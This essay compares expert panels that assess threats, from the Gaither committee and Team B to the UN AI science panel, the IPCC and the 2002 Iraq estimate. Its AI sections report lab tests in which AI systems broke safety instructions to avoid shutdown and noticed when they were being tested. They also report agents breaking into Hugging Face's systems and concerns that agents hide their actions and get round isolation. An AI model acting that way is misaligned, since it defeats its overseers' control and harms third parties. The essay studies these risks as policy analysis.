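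The Gaither committee reported on 7 November 1957, five weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published the secret report in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The Gaither committee was asked for a "broad-brush opinion" on the value and cost of various defences, and on how they would affect deterrence. It did not have to estimate Soviet forces, and took its figures from the intelligence agencies. Its members wrote that they had found no evidence since 1945 to refute the conclusion that Moscow was expansionist, which means they started with that conclusion and looked for reasons to abandon it.

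The committee forecast that the Soviet Union would probably have a "significant" force of ICBMs with megaton warheads by 1959, and that the United States probably would not. It expected the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, on which American deterrence rested, to be almost completely vulnerable by then under existing plans. It called the next two years critical and wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. It estimated that its whole programme would cost about $44 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

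The predicted effect gives some idea of how large a number "significant" meant. In a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan wrote that analysts at the time thought 100 Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all of the command's bases. In mid-1960 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

The committee's members complained of having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk. Yet in a footnote to their list of Soviet weapons, they described the approximate size of each figure as well established. They also relied on the short record of the 1950s to project that Soviet military spending might be double American spending within a decade if it kept growing at the same rate and American spending stayed flat.

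### The missile gap

The gap between a large Soviet missile force and a small American one became a political issue, but the agencies had produced the estimate behind it. Five days after the committee reported, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, they had no solid evidence for that figure. The Air Force had previously predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, because it thought Moscow would need that many to attack its American targets. CIA analysts then worked out from the bombers' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five rather than ten. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept their assumption about what Moscow aimed to do, and predicted 500 missiles instead.

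In February 1960 the agencies issued an estimate that counted missiles on launchers. The table compares it with the numbers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Each armed service's estimates matched its interests. The Air Force, which would get most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles. In a later estimate, the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures, and these were much closer to the truth. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the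 complaint to the CIA's director.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBM sites were most likely. That month's estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and said about 50. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

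The Gaither Committee fits the critics' theory less well than they often suggest. Eisenhower was reluctant to spend more and did not adopt most of the recommendations. His administration had not set out to find a larger threat, and the members did not invent the missile gap. They erred by accepting an estimate they could see had little support and building a $44 billion programme on it. Outsiders who take their numbers from an agency may make its mistake more influential, because readers think a second group has checked it.

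Some of the committee's advice was sound even without a missile gap. The committee wanted U.S. bombers ready to take off at short notice, because a surprise attack by Soviet bombers could already have caught them on the ground.

### How Team B came about

The 1976 exercise fits the theory much better. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of private citizens who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work, believed the estimates had understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons. In August 1975 its chairman, retired admiral George Anderson, proposed that outsiders produce a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, he found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could do a more thorough job than the agencies. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush,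 agreed.

The outsiders, known together as Team B, formed three panels. One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet air defences, and the third, led by Pipes, Soviet strategic objectives. The third panel first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), and finished by the end of the year. Powerbase's *Team B* lists Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as a member and Paul Nitze and Wolfowitz as advisers. Nitze had also helped write the Gaither Committee's report.

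Pipes and his colleagues stated in their report that the organisers chose them because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the objectives panel's outcome. The senators also found that the panel spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it should have been writing alternatives to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

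The Senate committee thought much better of the two technical panels than of the objectives panel. The technical panels' members and the agencies' analysts learned from each other, whereas the discussion of objectives barely changed positions on the larger issues. Test data can narrow a dispute about a missile's accuracy, but the same missile can fit several theories of what Soviet leaders wanted, so prior beliefs had more influence on the objectives panel.

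Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for appointing advocates, if readers know they are getting one side of a case. But someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, and the Senate committee found that they appeared there in garbled and one-sided form. Senator Gary Hart thought the whole exercise was cover for an effort to force the agencies to adopt a bleaker view.

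### What the objectives panel got wrong

American intelligence had found no deployed Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound. Pipes's panel found this hard to understand, because Soviet engineers had worked on such systems. It suggested that the Soviet Navy might already have deployed some without the Americans noticing.

That was possible, but Pipes's panel treated the missing evidence as a reason for suspicion, when it should have made the system seem less likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the system exists, and a 60% chance that American intelligence would have seen signs of it if it did. After a search finds nothing, the probability that it exists should fall to about 29%. If the Soviet Navy hid its work very well, the probability should fall by less, but it should not rise. The Rumsfeld Commission was entitled to call the absence of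 evidence weak evidence against a threat.

The panel also forecast that the Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had about 235 in service that year, and losses could not account for most of the difference. The Space Review puts the total ever built at almost 500, and production continued into the early 1990s. The members had assumed that a large and growing economy would support a rapid build-up, but Soviet growth was slowing.

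Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. Its defenders emphasise its criticism of the agencies' methods. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credited Team B with exposing "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. Pipes defended Team B in Commentary's *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), and the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council recommended the article to the officers who managed the estimates. The warning about mirror-imaging was useful, because Soviet military writers did discuss fighting and winning a nuclear war, and analysts who assumed that Moscow shared American ideas of deterrence could miss that. But it did not justify predicting twice as many bombers as the Soviet Union built.

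In a 1989 review of its own record, the CIA compared the agencies' forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces from 1974 to 1986 with what happened. It found that the agencies had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise those forces. The overestimates began two years before Team B, so the exercise cannot have caused them all, though it may have made them harder to correct. Pipes's panel was pressing the agencies to raise their estimates when their forecasts of modernisation were already too high.

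### The undercount of the 1960s

The board that proposed Team B had a legitimate complaint. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had given in the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the Pentagon had usually predicted too few, although many people believed it always exaggerated. By his count, even the high end of the forecast range reached the true number in only nine of 51 cases.

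The Soviet build-up shows how serious this was. An official estimate published by the Office of the Historian projected 250 to 350 operational Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1965. By October 1972 American analysts counted 1,527, compared with 1,054 for the United States. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, the agencies first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American number, then, when it came close, that it was unlikely to go much higher, and finally, when it did, that it would not seek decisive superiority.

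Wohlstetter was not neutral, since he had spent much of the 1950s warning that American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack. But anyone could check his comparison against the published record, and the comparison refutes the claim that official estimates always exaggerate. It does not show that an outside panel would have done better, because he studied the government's forecasts, not a panel's.

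Wohlstetter's finding is compatible with the CIA's later review because he counted launchers and bombers, while the review dealt mainly with the pace of modernisation. The 1972 arms agreement had frozen the number of ICBM launchers, so later forecasts were mainly about how quickly new missiles would replace old ones. Analysts had reason to distrust high numbers after the missile gap and low ones after the build-up. If a sponsor appoints a panel to correct the last decade's error, the agencies may already have reversed it.

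Critics of Team B also need to answer another of Wallop's objections. The Senate committee had judged the exercise by its procedures and declined to say whose estimates were right. Wallop thought it was impossible to judge the exercise without judging the estimates, since the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. Procedure does matter to a government that must act before it can know who is right. But a one-sided panel can be correct, and in 1966 a panel of pessimists might have forecast the ICBM force better than the agencies did.

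### Why the Killian panel did better

The most successful outside panel of the period also began with fear of a Soviet attack. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how technology could reduce the danger of a surprise attack. The group reported in February 1955 that the country was vulnerable and should develop long-range missiles quickly, so its success was not simply a result of being calmer than the Gaither Committee.

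But the panel treated ignorance of Soviet forces as a problem in its own right. It asked for more hard facts, so that the government would be less likely to grossly overestimate or underestimate the threat. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the panel's work on intelligence. He and Killian had already persuaded Eisenhower to approve the U-2 in November 1954, before the panel reported. The aircraft first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and its photographs helped show that the feared fleet of long-range bombers did not exist.

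Killian's panel and Team B differed because they were given different tasks. Expertise does not explain the difference, since Land also sat on the advisory board that proposed Team B. Eisenhower wanted ways to prevent a surprise, including better evidence, and Killian's panel produced a way to check whether its own fears were justified. The advisory board wanted to know whether the existing evidence could support a more alarming conclusion, and ambiguous evidence nearly always can. The Gaither Committee did ask for better intelligence, but its main proposals assumed that the threat was already known.

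The Hyland panel, a less famous group that advised the CIA on Soviet missiles, supports this explanation. Several of its members came from missile companies or the armed services' missile programmes, so they might have gained from a larger threat. In November 1958 they expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel therefore abandoned the idea of a Soviet crash programme, and the agencies followed it. Its members still expected as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, which was far too many. But they had made a forecast that could be checked, and they changed their minds when it proved wrong. In September 1961, after seeing satellite photographs, they put the number of working launch pads at no more than 25.

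### The charge that AI companies profit from alarm

Critics say the same interests shape warnings about AI. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, said that some large technology companies were promoting fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Strict licensing rules would cost a large company relatively little and might keep a small one out of the market. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of a similar strategy. Warnings can also advertise a company's model, because calling it dangerous can make it seem powerful.

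The critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay brought OpenAI much attention. But a cautious release of one early model doesn't show that the company was insincere or that warnings about much more capable models are wrong.

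Developers also have an incentive to call their models safe, especially if they want to sell them to hospitals or banks. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, which would have brought stricter legal duties. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. The same year, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote publicly that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

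The critics have interests as well. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made his accusation, so both had something to lose from strict licensing. Some of the people who warn about AI have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. A wish for higher sales does not explain his view, though he may still be wrong.

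An AI panel cannot correct for the companies' interests by discounting every warning, because a company may have reason to exaggerate a model's abilities to investors and play down its dangers to a legislature in the same month. In 1960, by contrast, a reader of the missile estimates could at least guess that the Air Force's figure would be high and the Army's low. A panel can compare what the company tells each audience. It should give more weight to an admission that could cost the company a sale or bring it stricter rules, and the most weight to test results that others can repeat.

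## The case for broad scientific panels that seek consensus

The sponsors of Team B could determine much of what it concluded by choosing its members. That would be far harder with 40 scientists from dozens of countries who work from published research and have to agree on what they write. Alarmists and sceptics on such a panel have to persuade each other, so a claim they both accept has probably survived the best objections to it. Outsiders can check the evidence, which readers of the Rumsfeld Commission's public summary could not do. A government that dislikes the result can't easily call it a rival's propaganda if its own scientists helped write it.

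A large panel should also make smaller errors, because individual mistakes partly cancel out, and they cancel more when members are more independent. If the errors of 40 members were unrelated, the typical error of their average would be about a sixth of a single member's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone had read the same papers, it would be about 72%. A panel of ten with the same correlation would do almost as well, at 74%.

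The need to agree probably protects a panel better against overstatement than against understatement. If a warning is correct and each of 40 members, judging separately, has a 95% chance of accepting it, the chance that all 40 accept it is only about 13% (0.95^40). A false warning that each member has a 30% chance of accepting would have practically no chance. Strict unanimity would therefore keep out nearly all false warnings and most true ones. It would block correct reassurances just as often, but readers tend to take silence about a danger to mean that the danger is small. Real panels discuss and compromise, and few insist on unanimity, but one would still expect the same imbalance.

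### How the UN panel came about

The most ambitious AI panel of this kind is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed it. According to Minkara (2026), that body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025), the panel's founding resolution, provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, so no country or company can hold more than 5% of the seats. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect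 their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report every year and can also produce briefs on particular subjects.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, which is a serious gap for a body that assesses threats. A criminal gang and an army could use the same AI system to find flaws in software, but the panel may assess only the gang's use. The resolution also calls for balance in geography, gender and discipline but not for a range of views on how dangerous AI is, so a panel could meet all its requirements and still consist of people who agree about the danger.

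The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointments were more contentious. Guterres chose the 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United States then asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, for terms that end on 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Ukrainian representative objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including the management of a state-owned bank.

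America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list along with Russia and China, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Despite this wide support, the vote weakens the claim that such a panel is hard to dismiss, because the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, rejected the panel before it had written anything. The panel's breadth seems to have mattered more in China. Fudan University's commentary *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the panel for replacing "a competition of opinions" with evidence, and emphasised that two Chinese scientists had taken part.

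### What the panel reported in July 2026

The members first met in March 2026. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models were getting better at recognising when somebody was testing them. The panel knew of no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also found that AI had brought measurable benefits in medicine, science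 and farming, though usually where trained people and working institutions already existed. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it had been deliberately cautious. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that she told journalists the members required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. A disclaimer in the report adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members did not name anyone who disagreed or define what probability they meant by "may" or "could". In February, Britain's representative had urged them to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. The July report gives the number of meetings but no such procedure.

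On economics, the members described the disagreement well enough for a finance minister to use. They reported that forecasts of AI's effect differ by a factor of ten, with low estimates putting its contribution to productivity at under 1% over a decade. They also cited a survey of economists and other experts whose median estimate was a contribution of about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement in that survey was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast the technology would advance.

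They were much vaguer about the worst dangers. They wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) will follow instructions. Both statements are true whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in three or one in a million, so members whose estimates differed by a factor of thousands could all agree to them. Published numbers were available here too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Those answers are weak evidence about the true probability, but they show how far experts disagree.

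The report's caution did not always reach its readers. The members wrote that AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the current rate of improvement continued. UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN's own summary, listed this among the panel's warnings but left out the condition. Guterres drew a lesson that the panel's mandate did not allow it to draw, telling governments "Do not wait", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

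### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. The United States backed the previous edition but, according to *Time*, did not back this one.

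The writers did not try to reach a single answer on every question. They wrote that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. They described several possible paths for the years to 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, and listed the main gaps in the evidence on each risk. Readers can see where experts disagree, but usually not how many hold each view or what evidence would change their minds.

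The two bodies' conclusions are not independent. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the lack of independent safety testing, and Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. If both misjudge something, it may be because they relied on the same papers.

### Climate science and the "least drama"

Neither AI body is old enough for anyone to check its forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN founded in 1988, has a much longer record. Hundreds of scientists write its assessments, and governments then approve the summary line by line. By contrast, the UN does not review or approve its AI panel's findings, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a UN press release on that panel's first thematic brief.

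Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that IPCC scientists more often understate climate change than exaggerate it. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they trust dispassionate colleagues more than excited ones. Many therefore demand stronger evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, and years of critics' accusations of alarmism have made them even more cautious. Among other evidence, Brysse and her colleagues cited satellite measurements showing that the sea rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the IPCC's best estimate for that period had been less than 2.

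The clearest case is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. Satellites had shown glaciers speeding up after Larsen B, an Antarctic ice shelf, collapsed in 2002, but the models could not reproduce this and the scientists could not agree on a number for it. The report's summary explained the omission and stated that it was not giving an upper bound. It also included a calculation that the faster flow would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range if it grew in step with warming.

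| IPCC report | Projected rise in sea level | Rapid loss from ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m by 2100 | Left out for West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m by the 2090s | Left out |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m by 2081–2100 | Included, except for a possible Antarctic collapse |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m by 2100 | Included where confidence was sufficient; almost 2 m not ruled out with very high emissions |

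These ranges use different starting dates and methods, so they are only roughly comparable. But someone planning a sea wall in 2007 would have seen the top of the range fall from 88 to 59 centimetres just as the evidence on ice was becoming more worrying. The 2007 report understated the danger in the number people were most likely to use, although the text described it honestly. The 2021 report handled the same problem better by giving a range in which the panel had reasonable confidence and separately describing a much larger rise that the panel could not exclude.

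"Least drama" describes the IPCC's treatment of ice better than its whole record. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared the sea-level projections in the IPCC's second assessment, from the mid-1990s, with what happened over the next 30 years. The middle projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres, and the actual rise was about 9. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, but other errors partly offset this. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC overestimated warming. It projected about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued as usual, but the actual rate was nearer 0.2°C, largely because greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate grew less than it had assumed.

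Consensus led the climate panel to understate risks mainly where the models were poor and the experts disagreed about a large effect. The risk of losing control of AI systems fits that description closely, which is a problem for an AI panel.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The same 2007 assessment contained a serious overstatement. The chapter on Asia, in the volume on the impacts of climate change, said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Some of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not have melted in 28 years. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

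The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's committee reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. But it found that reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication, that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly, and that the editors responsible for checking the authors' responses had not corrected this. The committee recommended that those editors make sure genuine controversies appear in the text, and that authors document that they have considered a range of scientific views.

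This error is weak evidence against consensus, since hardly anyone had consciously agreed to the claim. It appeared in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages, and not in the summary that governments had examined line by line. Careful negotiation protected the passages that many people argued over. The UN panel produced its July report in about three months, and it covers topics from cyberattacks to crop forecasts in under 60 pages. Probably only a few of the panel's 40 members could judge any given technical claim in it.

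The committee also criticised how the IPCC expressed uncertainty. The summary on impacts assigned high confidence to some statements that had little evidence behind them, and to others so vague that nobody could have disproved them. A group that has to agree will easily drift towards vague statements, because precise ones give members something to object to.

### The dissents in the 2002 Iraq estimate

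In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the IPCC should give more attention to minority views and to outcomes that its models could not capture. A panel that publishes dissent can print a precise sentence that some members reject, and explain who disagrees and why, instead of a vague sentence that everyone can accept. American intelligence agencies have long published dissent in their National Intelligence Estimates, but their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons shows that doing so can achieve little.

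Senators asked for the estimate in September 2002, while Congress was considering whether to authorise a war, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, writing that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons.

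The main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought they probably were not, though it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's analysts also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

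The agencies put the main dissent in a separate passage at the end of the key judgments, the few pages a busy reader was most likely to see. The doubts about African uranium were in an annex, dozens of pages after the claim they concerned. According to Dana Priest of the *Washington Post*, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond the five-page summary. A senior official told reporters in 2003 that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the whole 90-page document either.

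The public saw even less. Three days after finishing the secret estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper on the same subject. They mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not say which agencies disagreed. They removed "we judge" from many statements, which made opinions look like facts. They also left out an objection by Air Force intelligence, which did not believe that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

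After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed "groupthink", and found that managers had not used available methods for challenging assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocates. It also concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments by removing caveats from the public paper.

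The Silberman-Robb commission, appointed by the president, reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found that their judgment on biological weapons relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. It also found that the president's daily intelligence briefings had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the National Intelligence Estimate.

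The published dissents were right about the tubes, the nuclear programme and the drones. A reader who took them seriously would have had good reason to doubt the most frightening claim in the estimate. But publishing dissent can only reveal doubts that somebody already has, and no agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

The history also suggests that a panel should print a dissent next to the claim it disputes and keep it in every shorter or public version of the report. The panel should also explain which evidence the two sides interpret differently, because a minister who is told only that they disagree has no reason to prefer either side.

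There are good arguments against publishing dissents. Opponents of a policy can quote one sceptic out of 40 as though the experts were evenly divided, which is roughly what happened in press coverage of climate science for many years. Members who know that a dissent will get attention may have less reason to listen to colleagues. And readers may dismiss a divided panel, as Rumsfeld feared. But a panel can make it harder to exaggerate the division by saying how many members hold each view. Unanimity is also informative only if readers know that members were free to disagree.

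### Assigned and sincere dissenters

If no member disagrees, a chairman can ask someone to argue the other side. Experiments suggest that this helps, but less than sincere disagreement does. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters had openly asked someone to argue for it. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

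Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found a similar difference when managers and employees worked on an investment decision in small groups. Groups whose members agreed from the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. Assigning a devil's advocate reduced this bias, but genuine disagreement reduced it more. In a later experiment, Schulz-Hardt's team gave each group member only part of the information needed to find the best option. Groups whose members began with different preferences found that option more often, even when none of those preferences was correct. Disagreement seems to help partly because it makes people share what they know.

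The case for devil's advocates is stronger when the alternative is no dissent. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that just sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which may help explain why committees like consensus so much.

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours and involved strangers with nothing at stake. Experts who have argued in public for years might ignore a sincere opponent, as the two sides largely did in the Team B debate about Soviet objectives. Still, the results suggest that a panel should choose some members who already disagree, and assign a devil's advocate only for questions on which everyone agrees. For the Iraq estimate, that would have meant assigning one to the question of whether Iraq had any chemical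 or biological weapons left.

### When clear evidence may come too late

The UN panel calls its central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology moves so fast that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. A panel that waits until nearly all its members are convinced makes the dilemma worse, because it delays its warning until even the more skeptical members agree.

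The review of published research adds further delay. The panel reported in July 2026 that AI agents outperformed human researchers on certain AI research tasks lasting up to two hours, but did worse on tasks lasting eight hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had published those results in November 2024. The panel knew they were old and called them "a floor, not a ceiling". It also cited a finding that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, systems could complete tasks three to eight times as long after one year. A climate panel loses little by using year-old evidence, because the climate changes very little in a year.

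The panel partly addresses this problem by publishing briefs on single subjects. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident about ten weeks later, on 21 September. The brief defined loss of control as when people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an autonomous AI system, and it distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable systems might do. According to the United Nations, the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. This makes it harder for readers to mistake the lack of a forecast for reassurance.

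The panel considered two explanations for the break-in. The simpler was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" was that today's training can give agents their own goals and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide what they do. The press release also used dramatic language, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". If neglect explains most of what happened, a government could require better isolation of systems during tests. But if agents' own goals matter as much as the panel fears, better isolation might work only until the agents learned to get around it. So it would help to know how many of the 40 members thought the second explanation was the more important one.

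The break-in also illustrates the dilemma. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of the three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel could write with much more confidence after all three had occurred together in the attack on Hugging Face, but by then it was too late for the warning to help the company.

A panel could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on what evidence would change its mind, because members would then settle most of the argument before the evidence arrived. Members who put the chance of a serious loss of control at 1% and at 30% may never agree on a forecast. But they might agree to issue a warning within two weeks if repeated tests showed an AI agent copying itself to an outside computer without permission.

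## Whether a panel should report what is possible or what is likely

The three views of outside panels first differ on what a panel should tell the government that appointed it. Its members can follow a possibility standard and report what could happen, or what nobody can rule out, or they can follow a likelihood standard and report how probable each outcome is. People who think official estimates understate threats tend to prefer the possibility standard, because agencies that wait for proof leave out dangers they can't yet demonstrate. Critics of outside panels tend to prefer the likelihood standard, because almost anything frightening is possible. Members of broad scientific panels often write "may" and "could" without choosing a standard.

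The same evidence can produce an alarming report or a calm one, depending on whether the panel reports what is possible or what is likely. In *Assessing the Assessment*, Cirincione (2000) quoted a passage from the 1995 missile estimate in which the agencies wrote that India, Israel and Japan, all friendly to the United States, might each need only five years to build an ICBM if they wanted one, but would probably not spend the money. A panel could have warned of three new ICBM powers by 2000 if it reported only what was possible, but would not have mentioned them if it reported only what was likely. The Rumsfeld Commission later gave the same five-year figure for North Korea and Iran.

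The gap between what is possible and what is likely widens with every uncertain step a threat requires. Suppose a new missile requires a political decision, foreign parts, a working engine and a warhead that survives re-entry, and each step has a 50% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The whole sequence then has about a 6% chance. But it is still possible, so a panel that reports what is possible would describe it in the same words as a threat with only one step left.

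### The 1999 missile estimate

In September 1999 the US intelligence agencies published a summary of a new missile estimate that covered both what countries could do and what they were likely to do. Robert Walpole, who oversaw the estimate, explained the change to a Senate subcommittee the following February. According to *Future Asian, Middle Eastern Missiles Could Pose Greater Threat* (2000), from the US government news service USINFO, he said that earlier intelligence reports had concentrated on the most likely scenarios, while the Rumsfeld Commission had looked only at what a country could do. He thought an honest analysis needed both.

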